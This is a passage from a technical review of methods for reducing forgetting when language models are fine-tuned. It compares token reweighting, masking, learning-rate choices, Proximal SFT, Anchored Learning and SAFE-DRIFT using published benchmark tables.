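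$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. The table gives average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples, with LLaMA-2-7B for medicine and Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 16.7 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 16.8 |
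| DFT | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| DFT with KL penalty | 42.0 | 28.8 |

In mathematics, nearly all of the gain comes from DFT's weights. In medicine, the weights and the penalty each lowered accuracy when used alone, but together they raised it by 10.6 points. Most of the medical scores are not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. All three medical tests cover the subject of the training data, so the results are evidence about drift and target accuracy rather than forgetting. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) nevertheless describes using the combination to train a 744-billion-parameter model for tool use, with a KL penalty of 0.1.

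### Masking high-perplexity tokens

A blunter approach is to drop improbable tokens from the loss altogether. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, use the starting model to compute the *perplexity* of every token in the demonstrations. For a single token, perplexity is one over its probability, the same number as the weight in the policy-gradient form. They mask every token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4:

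$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_t \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{p^{\text{base}}_t} \leq 2.5\right] \log p_t$$

This masks 20–24% of the tokens. They still appear in the context for later tokens, but the model doesn't learn to produce them.

The experiments used LoRA to fine-tune two instruction-tuned models on Python programming or mathematics, then tested them on other tasks, including database queries, science questions and school arithmetic. The figures are percentage changes relative to each model's original score, not percentage points.

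| Model and target | SFT: target | SFT: other tasks | Masked: target | Masked: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −21.8 | −38.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | −22.8 | −36.7 | +7.8 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −2.2 | −34.7 | +3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −17.8 | −14.1 | +6.4 | −0.3 |

Masking removed nearly all the forgetting. But ordinary SFT made both models worse at the task they were trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how much masking would help when SFT works. The masked model in the first row also didn't improve on its target task, so we would expect it to forget little.

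Perplexity also predicts damage only weakly among answers written by other models, and it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of improbable token. A token may have a probability of 0.05 because the model spreads probability over twenty reasonable words, or because it puts nearly all the probability on another word.

### Confident conflicts

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, separate these cases with entropy, $H_t = -\sum_k p_{t,k} \log p_{t,k}$, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and near zero when it puts almost all of it on one. They call a token with both low probability and low entropy a *confident conflict*. In their example, the model gives "ball" nearly all the probability, but the training answer contains "truncated icosahedron". In their data, many of these tokens are people's names, rare technical terms or errors.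 A model's own answers contain very few confident conflicts, because when one token has nearly all the probability, the model rarely samples another. This would help to explain why RL causes less forgetting.

To test the idea, they dropped from the loss every token in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, and forgetting almost disappeared. This shows that these tokens matter, but because the comparison was with ordinary SFT, it doesn't separate the effect of the model's confidence from that of the token's low probability. Masking an equal number of improbable tokens where the model was unsure would separate the two.

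The proposed explanation is that an improbable token produces a much larger gradient when the model confidently predicts a different token than when the model is uncertain. For the gradient with respect to the logits, the difference is modest. If the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.001, this gradient has length 1.41 when one other token holds all the remaining probability, and about 1 when the rest is spread over many tokens. Any greater damage must come from how the network's weights produce the logits, perhaps because a confident prediction relies on knowledge that many contexts share.

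Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) replaces the hard mask with a sliding weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EAFT}} = -\sum_t \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}\, \log p_t$$

The entropy covers only the twenty most likely tokens. This takes much less computation than the full entropy, and the two values are almost perfectly correlated. The weight is 1 if those twenty tokens are equally likely, and 0.30 in the three-answer example. If another token has probability 0.999 and the demonstrated token has 0.001, the weight is 0.003.

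Diao and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions from a 235-billion-parameter teacher. In each cell of the table, the first number is average accuracy in mathematics, and the second is the change on three general benchmarks covering knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen 2.5 32B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
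| Before training | 68.3 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| SFT | 69.4 / −4.6 | 66.5 / −3.2 | 40.1 / −6.0 |
| DFT | 63.5 / −3.0 | 55.3 / −4.1 | 36.4 / −8.4 |
| EAFT | 69.3 / −1.0 | 65.5 / −1.1 | 39.4 / −3.9 |

EAFT kept nearly all of SFT's gain and forgot between a fifth and two thirds as much. The pattern was the same on medical questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 72.6% to 73.6% and lost 4.8 points elsewhere, while EAFT reached 73.7% and lost 1.6. In tool use, EAFT lost 3.6 points compared with SFT's 6.3, but it gained 0.3 points on the target compared with SFT's 0.9. The researchers chose each run's checkpoint by its average over all the benchmarks, which favored checkpoints that forgot less to some extent.

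The DFT row is a problem for the explanation because DFT caused more forgetting than SFT on two of the three models. Diao and colleagues argue that methods based on probability alone may amplify the updates from confident conflicts, but DFT's formula reduces them, giving such a token a weight of 0.001 where EAFT gives 0.003. If these tokens were the main cause of forgetting, DFT should have prevented most of it.

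DFT and EAFT differ far more on tokens that the model already predicts well. If a token has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has the remaining 0.01, SFT and DFT both push the first token's logit by about 0.01, and EAFT pushes it by about 0.0002. EAFT's advantage over ten epochs may therefore come partly from its much smaller updates on such tokens.

### Trust in the demonstrated token

Xie and colleagues put these methods into a common framework. Where SFT trains toward a target that gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1, they write a more general target at each position:

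$$Q_t = \gamma_t\, \delta_{y_t} + (1 - \gamma_t)\, \tilde{\pi}_t$$

The one-hot distribution $\delta_{y_t}$ represents the demonstration, $\gamma_t$ is how much to trust it, and $\tilde{\pi}_t$ is a distribution over alternatives. For any fixed target $Q_t$, the gradient on the logits is the model's predicted distribution minus $Q_t$.

Xie and colleagues show that multiplying a token's loss by a weight $w_t$ is the same as training toward a mixture of the observed token, with trust $\gamma_t = w_t$, and the model's own current prediction $p_t$, with weight $1-w_t$. The gradient is then $p_t - w_t \delta_{y_t} - (1-w_t)\,p_t$, which equals $w_t(p_t - \delta_{y_t})$, the ordinary SFT gradient times the weight. SFT sets the trust to 1 for every token, masking sets it to 0 or 1, DFT uses the token's probability and EAFT uses the normalised entropy. Under DFT, a token with a probability of 0.3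 has a target of 0.51, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a target of about 0.002.

Down-weighting doesn't prevent drift because the alternative in this form is the *current* model, which changes during training, so nothing pulls it back. In the three-answer example, if the model is trained only on B, DFT follows exactly the same path as SFT toward the B-heavy model, but more slowly. A KL penalty makes the fixed base model the alternative instead. In the anchored version of DFT with a penalty of 0.05, the base model makes up 98% of the target for a token with a probability of 0.001.

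Xie and colleagues propose a third alternative, a blend of the current model and a teacher:

$$\tilde{\pi}_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta}\, \pi_{\text{teacher},t}^{\,\eta}$$

In Target-SFT, the trust placed in a token still equals the token's probability under the model, but when that probability is low, training relies more on the teacher's distribution. The method reportedly did best across ten combinations of dataset and model. All ten test reasoning, so the results support the claim that Target-SFT improves performance on the target task, but they don't show how well the model retains its other abilities.

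### The cost to new knowledge

An improbable token may be noise or an arbitrary choice of words, but it may also be what the model needs to learn. If a position has two possible tokens and the demonstrated one has a probability of 0.001, DFT takes about 130 times as many small gradient steps on the logits as SFT to raise that probability to 0.5. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries that people typed into a search engine, Wu, Zhou and colleagues found that SFT improved accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

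EAFT should do better when the model lacks knowledge and its predictions are uncertain, since high entropy keeps the weight high. Its medical results fit this, although SFT gained only one point there, so EAFT had little gain to lose. However, Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT is unsuitable for replacing outdated facts, and that it will preserve a model's confident errors as readily as its correct predictions. When they masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the 4B model's mathematics score fell from 68.3% before training to 65.6%. They take this as evidence that confident conflicts contain information the model needs, but the mask also removed many tokens that it already predicted correctly.

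### What the weights change

Li and colleagues re-examined these methods in September 2026 and pointed out that the weights are never negative. At any one position, a weight can therefore enlarge, shrink or remove the SFT update, but not reverse it. Across many positions, the weights still change the direction in which the network's parameters move, because they change how much each position contributes to the total.

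Three base models were trained with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics examples. In each cell, the first number is average accuracy in mathematics, and the second is average accuracy on three general benchmarks. ProFit, another masking method, drops tokens whose current probability is below a threshold.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen3 4B Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 / 25.7 | 10.0 / 39.3 | 22.0 / 43.9 |
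| SFT | 15.5 / 31.2 | 21.9 / 41.0 | 20.0 / 48.2 |
| ProFit | 26.9 / 30.5 | 34.4 / 41.8 | 32.7 / 46.4 |
| DFT | 32.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 41.0 | 34.7 / 45.6 |
| EAFT | 14.4 / 32.2 | 22.7 / 41.7 | 19.8 / 48.4 |
| SCALE | 37.8 / 33.3 | 43.6 / 45.4 | 36.6 / 48.3 |

Plain SFT raised the general scores of all three models, so this is a poor test of forgetting. The results for learning are the reverse of those Diao and colleagues found. DFT learned by far the most of the three methods with published loss weights above, and EAFT learned about as much as SFT. On code, the evidence for DFT is mixed. In Li and colleagues' runs, DFT scored higher than SFT on the 1.5B model (32.8% against 30.2%) but lower on the other two, including Qwen3 4B (40.0% against 45.7%). Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained three other models on general instructions, and DFT had the higher average on code for all three.

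The last row suggests what DFT may be doing in mathematics. SCALE, Li and colleagues' own method, first trains a LoRA adapter with ordinary SFT and freezes it. It then learns gates that set how strongly to apply the adapter at each token and in each part of the network. The gates can be negative, so SCALE can reverse an SFT update as well as weaken it. This second stage is trained only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions, with no reward for the demonstrated answer. When the researchers trained the gates with the usual SFT loss instead, the 1.5B model averaged 16.2% rather than 37.8%.

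Sharpening the model's predictions, without adding information about which answers are right, was therefore enough to more than double its score. DFT also sharpens a model's existing predictions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested it by sampling at a temperature of 1, which often produces bad tokens when a model's probability is spread widely. Much of DFT's gain on these models could therefore come from sharpening rather than from avoiding damage. That would also explain why it helped much less with instruction-tuned models, whose predictions are usually sharp already.

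The reversal that occurs when gates go below zero also mattered. Preventing it cut the 1.5B model's mathematics score from 37.1% to 20.1% but raised the score by 2.8 points in one test on code, so the best correction depends on the task.

None of these comparisons tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Diao and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ throughout, and Li and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for all their mathematics runs. Wu, Tam and colleagues attribute the success of masking to smaller changes in the model's weights, which a lower learning rate might also achieve. Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting and Proximal SFT, two similar methods, limit the size of the updates more directly.

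## The view that training moves too far or too fast

Some researchers doubt that imitating good answers in itself causes much forgetting. They blame high learning rates, too many epochs or poor data. Joshi and colleagues removed most of the forgetting in reruns that kept the same answers, which is strong evidence for this view.

Moving too far and moving too fast are different faults. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant of it, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the sum of the learning rates over a run roughly limits how far a weight can move. In the three-answer example, only the distance matters, because every small learning rate takes the model along the same path toward B. The model is 0.68 nats from the base when it reaches 95% accuracy, whether that takes a hundred steps or a thousand. If a real model trained at a lower rate reaches the same target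 accuracy with less forgetting, then either large steps themselves do some harm, or the higher rate keeps moving the model after its accuracy has stopped rising.

### Lower learning rates on medical and shopping tasks

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, chose two tasks that open models do badly. In MedCalc, the model reads a patient note and works out a clinical quantity such as a risk score. MedCalc has about 10,100 training examples with written reasoning. In ESCI, the model decides whether a product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant to a shopper's query. ESCI has 49,000 training examples, which the researchers used both with and without reasoning. They measured general ability as the average score on instruction following, school arithmetic and programming, and chose each run's checkpoint only by its accuracy on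 the target task.

On both tasks, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ generally gave a better trade-off than higher rates, including the $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ common in earlier studies of forgetting. The table gives averages on MedCalc for three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

| Method | Rate $10^{-6}$: target / general | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$: target / general |
|---|---|---|
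| SFT | 53.4 / 69.2 | 55.8 / 38.1 |
| SFT with a penalty on weight changes | 50.6 / 69.7 | 55.5 / 39.5 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 19.8 / 72.7 | 40.1 / 64.4 |
| Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting | 50.1 / 71.7 | 54.2 / 50.2 |

For plain SFT, the higher rate raised target accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. The lower rate still caused some forgetting. Gemma3-4B had a general score of 67.3% after SFT at that rate. Averaging its weights with the original ones raised the score to 76.4% but also undid most of what it had learned.

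To explain the result, Lin, Wang and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor. The expected code length of text drawn from a distribution $P$ is the model's average loss on it, so training changes the code length by

$$\Delta L(P) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}) - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose training shortens the code for the target task by $\Delta_\star$. Under their assumptions, the code for the general data lengthens by at most

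$$\Delta L(P_{\text{general}}) \leq k_1 \Delta_\star + k_2 \Delta_\star^2 \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step, measured as a change in the model's distribution, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so even tiny steps leave room for a loss of $k_1 \Delta_\star$. This is also only an upper bound. It gives small steps a stronger guarantee without proving that large steps do more damage.

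In a second theorem, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of improbable tokens in an example. Four times as many such tokens would halve the safe step. The researchers use this to explain why ESCI training on labels alone tolerated the higher learning rate. But labels alone also give the model much less text to imitate than labels with reasoning do, so the number of improbable tokens is not the only difference between the two kinds of training.

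In this theory, $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend mainly on how much training changes the model at improbable tokens. The researchers' own method, *Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting* (TALR), therefore weakens those updates. It starts from weights $w_i$ that sum to one and minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \tau \sum_i w_i \log w_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p_i$$

The first term favours tokens with a low loss, and the second stops a few tokens from taking all the weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ell_i + \tau(\log w_i + 1) + \mu = 0$, where $\mu$ is the multiplier that makes the weights sum to one. Solving for the weight gives

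$$w_i \propto e^{-\ell_i/\tau} = p_i^{1/\tau}$$

TALR weights each token's loss by $p_i^{1/\tau}$, with a minimum weight so that no token drops out entirely. Setting $\tau = 1$ would give the same weight as Dynamic Fine-Tuning, but TALR sets $\tau$ from the typical token loss in each batch. A token whose loss equals $\tau$ has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss has a weight of 0.05, so a token's weight depends on how its loss compares with the rest of its batch.

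In this experiment, the learning rate mattered more than TALR's token weights. At the higher learning rate, TALR scored 12 points higher than plain SFT on general ability and less than two points lower on the target task. At the lower rate, it scored 2.5 points higher on general ability and 3.3 points lower on the target. Plain SFT at the lower rate scored 19 points higher on general ability than TALR at the higher rate, and less than a point lower on the target.

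### A mild run and an aggressive one

Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, fine-tuned the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, both mildly and aggressively on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The aggressive run used five epochs, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and large LoRA matrices. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | GSM8K (target) | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
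|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild SFT | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |

The mild run improved arithmetic with almost no loss elsewhere, so SFT doesn't automatically cause forgetting. The aggressive run made the model worse at everything, including the target task, so its settings were bad, and it doesn't show what happens when higher learning rates do improve the target. Nie designed this run as a stress test and changed several settings together, so the results can't separate the effects of the learning rate, the number of epochs and the adapter size.

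Severe losses still appear in recent work. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 points. On prompts that combined mathematics with formatting instructions, fine-tuning raised mathematical correctness from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the fine-tuned model failed to follow the formatting instructions.

### Fixed prompts and poor solutions

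Training data can also make SFT look worse than it needs to. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model generalises to new versions of the task it trained on, using Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and General Points, a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. This differs from retention, because a model could master every version of Sokoban while forgetting how to program.

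In Sokoban, every training prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When test prompts asked for the digits 1 to 4 instead, success rose briefly during training and then collapsed to almost zero. To find out why, the researchers built a "fake" environment in which the prompt asked for digits but the scoring accepted only the original words. Success in this environment closely followed success on the ordinary task. The model had learned to play but kept using the original words regardless of the prompt's instruction about move names, which had never changed in training.

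The remedy was to give the moves four random names in each training example and state what each name meant. Success on unseen names rose sharply, success in the fake environment collapsed, and accuracy on the original version stayed high. Keeping the model close to its starting point helped less with new instructions and in some cases slightly reduced performance on the original task.

Varying the prompts was not enough for harder puzzles, so the researchers also added worked reasoning to the training data. They took this reasoning from correct answers by a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained on each task with RL. It improved results on larger Sokoban grids, puzzles with two boxes and card games with five cards. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the RL baselines. These experiments did not test unrelated abilities. However, the models followed the new instructions early in training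 and later stopped, so narrow prompts can weaken instruction following at least within the target task.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested the effect of answer quality. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 20,000 mathematics problems with two sets of solutions, neither of which contained long exploratory reasoning. One set was checked solutions from Qwen3-32B, and the other was human-written solutions that were often short and sometimes missed steps. With the checked solutions, the model's IFEval score rose from 64.2% to 71.7%, and its score on a programming benchmark rose from 37.5% to 40.3%. With the human solutions, the scores fell to 52.8% and 20.4%. The training settings were the same, so the difference came from the data. But the checked solutions came from a model in the same family as Qwen3-14B-Base, so their more familiar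 style could have helped along with their quality.

### When the smaller learning rate did more damage

In another experiment, Ren and colleagues found the opposite of what the sceptical view predicts. They trained the same base model on 20,480 correct mathematics solutions with long reasoning, again from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the model's IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At the lower rate of $10^{-5}$, it fell to 40.5%, and a second epoch raised it only to 41.6%.

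In their longer runs, over eight epochs at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, scores on many benchmarks fell steeply, recovered and then passed the base model's. The smaller learning rate may have left the model near the bottom of that dip. As a rough check, the table orders the results by the sum of the learning rates in each run. The sum allows for warm-up and assumes that the rate then decays to zero. Scores from the eight-epoch run are averages over three random seeds.

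| Point in training | Sum of learning rates ($\times 10^{-4}$) | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 64.2 | 61.8 | 14.7 |
| Eight-epoch run, step 20 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 40.8 | 24.3 |
| One epoch at $10^{-5}$ | 4 | 40.5 | 58.6 | 28.7 |
| Eight-epoch run, step 40 | 6.4 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| Two epochs at $10^{-5}$ | 8 | 41.6 | 69.4 | 39.0 |
| One epoch at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 20 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 44.3 |
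| Eight-epoch run, step 80 | 24 | 58.2 | 71.5 | 48.3 |
| Eight-epoch run, step 640 | 160 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |

On the whole, the model trained at the smaller learning rate seems to have followed much the same path as in the eight-epoch run, but stopped at a worse point. On eight of the study's nine benchmarks, the score after one epoch at $10^{-5}$ lies between the scores at steps 20 and 40 of the eight-epoch run. However, the IFEval score after two epochs is somewhat lower than its place in the order would suggest.

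Response length helps to explain why the model scores so badly at step 20. On IFEval prompts, the base model's output averaged 3,700 tokens. At step 20 the average was 28,300, close to the limit of 32,768, and by step 640 it was back to 3,800. At first the model seems to learn to reason at length without learning to finish. Many of its low scores may therefore come from answers that were cut off at the limit, and its ability to follow instructions could be less damaged than it looks.

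The starting model and data also differ from those used by Lin, Wang and colleagues. Qwen3-14B-Base had no separate instruction tuning to lose, and its new examples could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Even the smaller learning rate here was ten times the $10^{-6}$ that worked well on MedCalc. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a low learning rate can protect a model that quickly learns short answers and can also leave a model only halfway through learning to reason at length.

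Longer training does not reliably restore lost performance either. Granite-4.1-8B-Base's IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3% by the end of training, though its mathematics improved greatly. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every benchmark. In the three models that Ren and colleagues tested for safety, long-reasoning SFT made harmful requests succeed more often. The increase was much smaller when they trained on the same answers with the reasoning removed.

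They also trained for 16 epochs at a constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which eventually lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics. But the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to whether training has gone too far. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, eight epochs on 2,500 examples gave higher scores than one epoch on 20,000 examples, both on IFEval (63.4% versus 59.8%) and on AIME24 (61.7% versus 48.0%).

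### Proximal SFT

If the right amount of movement is hard to find by tuning the learning rate, training can limit movement explicitly. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow a limit from PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used RL algorithm. PPO keeps a recent copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and compares the two models' probabilities for each token:

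$$r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It then maximises

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Positive-only data treats every demonstrated token as good, so Proximal SFT sets $A_t = 1$. If the ratio is below $1-\epsilon$, clipping would raise it, so the minimum is still $r_t$. If the ratio is above $1+\epsilon$, the minimum is $1+\epsilon$. The loss therefore simplifies to

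$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_t,\, 1+\epsilon)\big]$$

The gradient of this loss is $-r_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ while the ratio is below $1+\epsilon$, and zero above it. Just after the copy is made, every ratio is 1, so the gradient equals the SFT gradient. The limit has an effect only when several updates share the same copy.

In the experiments $\epsilon$ was 0.28. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 gets no further push once it passes 0.64, and one that starts at 0.001 gets none once it passes 0.00128. If no update overshot the limit, the second token would need 26 successive copies to reach 0.5. But updates can overshoot, because the gradient disappears only after the ratio has passed the limit. The copy has to be updated during training, because with a fixed copy a token would get no further push once its probability had risen 28% above its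 starting value.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on mathematics solutions with long reasoning. Each cell lists average accuracy in mathematics, average accuracy on seven other benchmarks, and the score on IFEval, one of those seven.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 / 59.9 / 73.9 | 20.1 / 52.7 / 78.1 |
| SFT | 48.0 / 57.9 / 54.4 | 36.8 / 50.5 / 33.5 |
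| SFT with KL penalty | 47.1 / 57.4 / 55.4 | 34.5 / 49.3 / 34.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 / 61.3 / 73.0 | 35.9 / 59.3 / 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after an SFT warm-up | 48.2 / 58.5 / 55.1 | 38.4 / 53.5 / 33.1 |

Proximal SFT scored about one point lower in mathematics than plain SFT but kept most of the models' instruction following. Starting with plain SFT recovered the lost point, but IFEval scores then fell as far as they did under SFT alone. The damage seems to happen early, and adding the limit later doesn't repair it. When RL followed each method, the models that began with Proximal SFT finished about one point ahead in mathematics.

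Two features of the comparison could exaggerate the benefit of clipping. IFEval answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which could penalise a model that had learned to reason at length before answering. The table also has no run of plain SFT at a lower learning rate, so it doesn't show whether clipping works better than lowering the learning rate.

### Anchored Learning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, do make that comparison. Their method, *Anchored Learning*, first fine-tunes a model in the usual way and freezes the result, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. It then returns to the base model and approaches the frozen model in stages. At stage $t$, the target is a mixture of the current model and the frozen one:

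$$q^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi^{(t)} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}$$

The current model trains to match this target, and the result becomes the starting point for the next mixture. Since KL divergence is convex in its first argument, the target is never too far from the current model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^{(t)} \,\|\, \pi^{(t)}) \leq \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi^{(t)})$$

In the three-answer example, if the frozen model is the B-heavy one (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first target is (0.325, 0.60, 0.075). This target is 0.20 nats from the base model, within the bound of 0.42. The next target is (0.19, 0.75, 0.06).

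If the model matched every target exactly, it would end up at the frozen SFT model. After $t$ stages, only a share $(1-\alpha)^t$ of the base model would remain in the mixture, about 3% after five stages at $\alpha = 0.5$. The main experiments mix logits instead of probabilities, but exact matching would lead to the same end point. So the theory limits how far the model moves in each stage, but not how far it moves in total. It also applies only to the target prompts. Any advantage in retention has to come from inexact matching or from how the gradual route affects behaviour on other prompts.

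The comparison used SFT at learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$. Each cell shows target accuracy, then the average over six tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and programming. iGSM is a synthetic set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and target | Base | SFT, $10^{-5}$ | SFT, $10^{-6}$ | Anchored Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, iGSM | 18.4 / 57.1 | 100.0 / 1.7 | 93.0 / 49.6 | 93.6 / 53.3 |
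| Qwen 2.5 3B, MedCalc | 13.3 / 57.1 | 57.4 / 2.6 | 54.4 / 47.8 | 56.3 / 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, IFEval | 39.8 / 57.1 | 69.4 / 51.6 | 44.9 / 55.4 | 65.2 / 54.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, iGSM | 16.6 / 43.2 | 100.0 / 2.6 | 64.8 / 42.4 | 99.4 / 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedCalc | 7.8 / 43.2 | 54.7 / 2.8 | 51.3 / 41.3 | 56.4 / 42.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 35.6 / 43.2 | 65.6 / 36.9 | 64.2 / 40.3 | 60.0 / 43.0 |

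On iGSM and MedCalc, reducing the learning rate alone prevented most of the damage. Anchored Learning kept one to four points more general ability, but its larger advantage was in learning the target tasks. At the lower rate, SFT barely improved Qwen on IFEval, while Anchored Learning reached 65.2%. On iGSM, SFT left Llama at 64.8%, while Anchored Learning reached 99.4%. SFT may have needed more steps at that rate or a slightly higher rate, and the comparison includes no rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$.

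Anchored Learning scored up to 6.4 points lower on the target task than SFT at the higher rate, though it did slightly better on MedCalc with Llama. The researchers estimate that it also takes 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. The extra protection may matter more when a model learns several tasks in turn. After training on iGSM, MedCalc and then IFEval, Qwen still scored 70.0% on iGSM with Anchored Learning, compared with 33.0% with SFT at the lower rate. The two methods' scores on the general benchmarks were almost equal.

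### Choosing examples by their likely side effects

*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) chooses which examples to train on without changing the SFT loss. It needs a large pool of candidate examples, a small set that represents the target task, and a *reference set* of prompts on which the model should keep its old behaviour.

For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, KL from base on the reference prompts is approximately

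$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the same kind of sensitivity measure as in Lai and colleagues' forgetting risk. If $g$ is the gradient of the target loss, the best small update solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; -g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta \leq \rho, \quad \|\Delta\theta\| \leq \varepsilon$$

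The budget $\rho$ limits the drift, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the update. When both limits bind, the solution points along $-(F + a I)^{-1} g$, where the two limits determine the positive number $a$. Suppose two directions help the target equally, but a step in one causes 25 times as much drift as an equal step in the other. With drift values of 25 and 1 in $F$ and $a = 1$, the update moves 13 times as far in the direction that causes less drift. SAFE-DRIFT then picks examples whose combined gradients come close to this update, working in a much smaller space because the full matrix is too large to use. It then runs ordinary SFT on those examples.

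How much SAFE-DRIFT reduces the gain on the target task depends on how much that task shares with the reference tasks. On medical questions, 77% of candidate examples would have helped the target at least partly through directions that also affected the reference tasks. SAFE-DRIFT raised accuracy on MedQA by 1.5 points, less than half the 3.3 points from randomly choosing the same number of examples, but the score on TruthfulQA fell by 0.038 instead of 0.069. In programming, the target gains were close, at 13.2 points with SAFE-DRIFT and 13.6 with random selection. The change in a measure of stereotyping was also smaller with SAFE-DRIFT, but it varied too much between runs to show a clear difference.

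Jung and colleagues also compared SAFE-DRIFT with replay, which mixes reference examples into the data, in the programming experiment. SAFE-DRIFT produced a larger target gain and less drift than replay at either 10% or 20% of the data. Adding a KL penalty to other selection methods also reduced their drift, but usually lowered target accuracy.

The method requires computing a gradient for every candidate before training begins. Those gradients become less accurate as training changes the model, so SAFE-DRIFT works best when fine-tuning is already gentle. The method also depends on the choice of reference prompts, since the budget directly covers only the behaviour they represent. Some protection can extend to other behaviour. In the medical experiments, accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, stayed above the base model's even when the reference set excluded BBQ.

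## Whether training on the model's own wording prevents the shift

A lower learning rate limits how far a set of answers can move a model. Another approach is to have the model rewrite the good answers in its own words, or to use them to grade the model's own attempts. If the shift comes from wording the model would be unlikely to produce itself, either method should prevent most of it, even on tasks where no program can check an answer.

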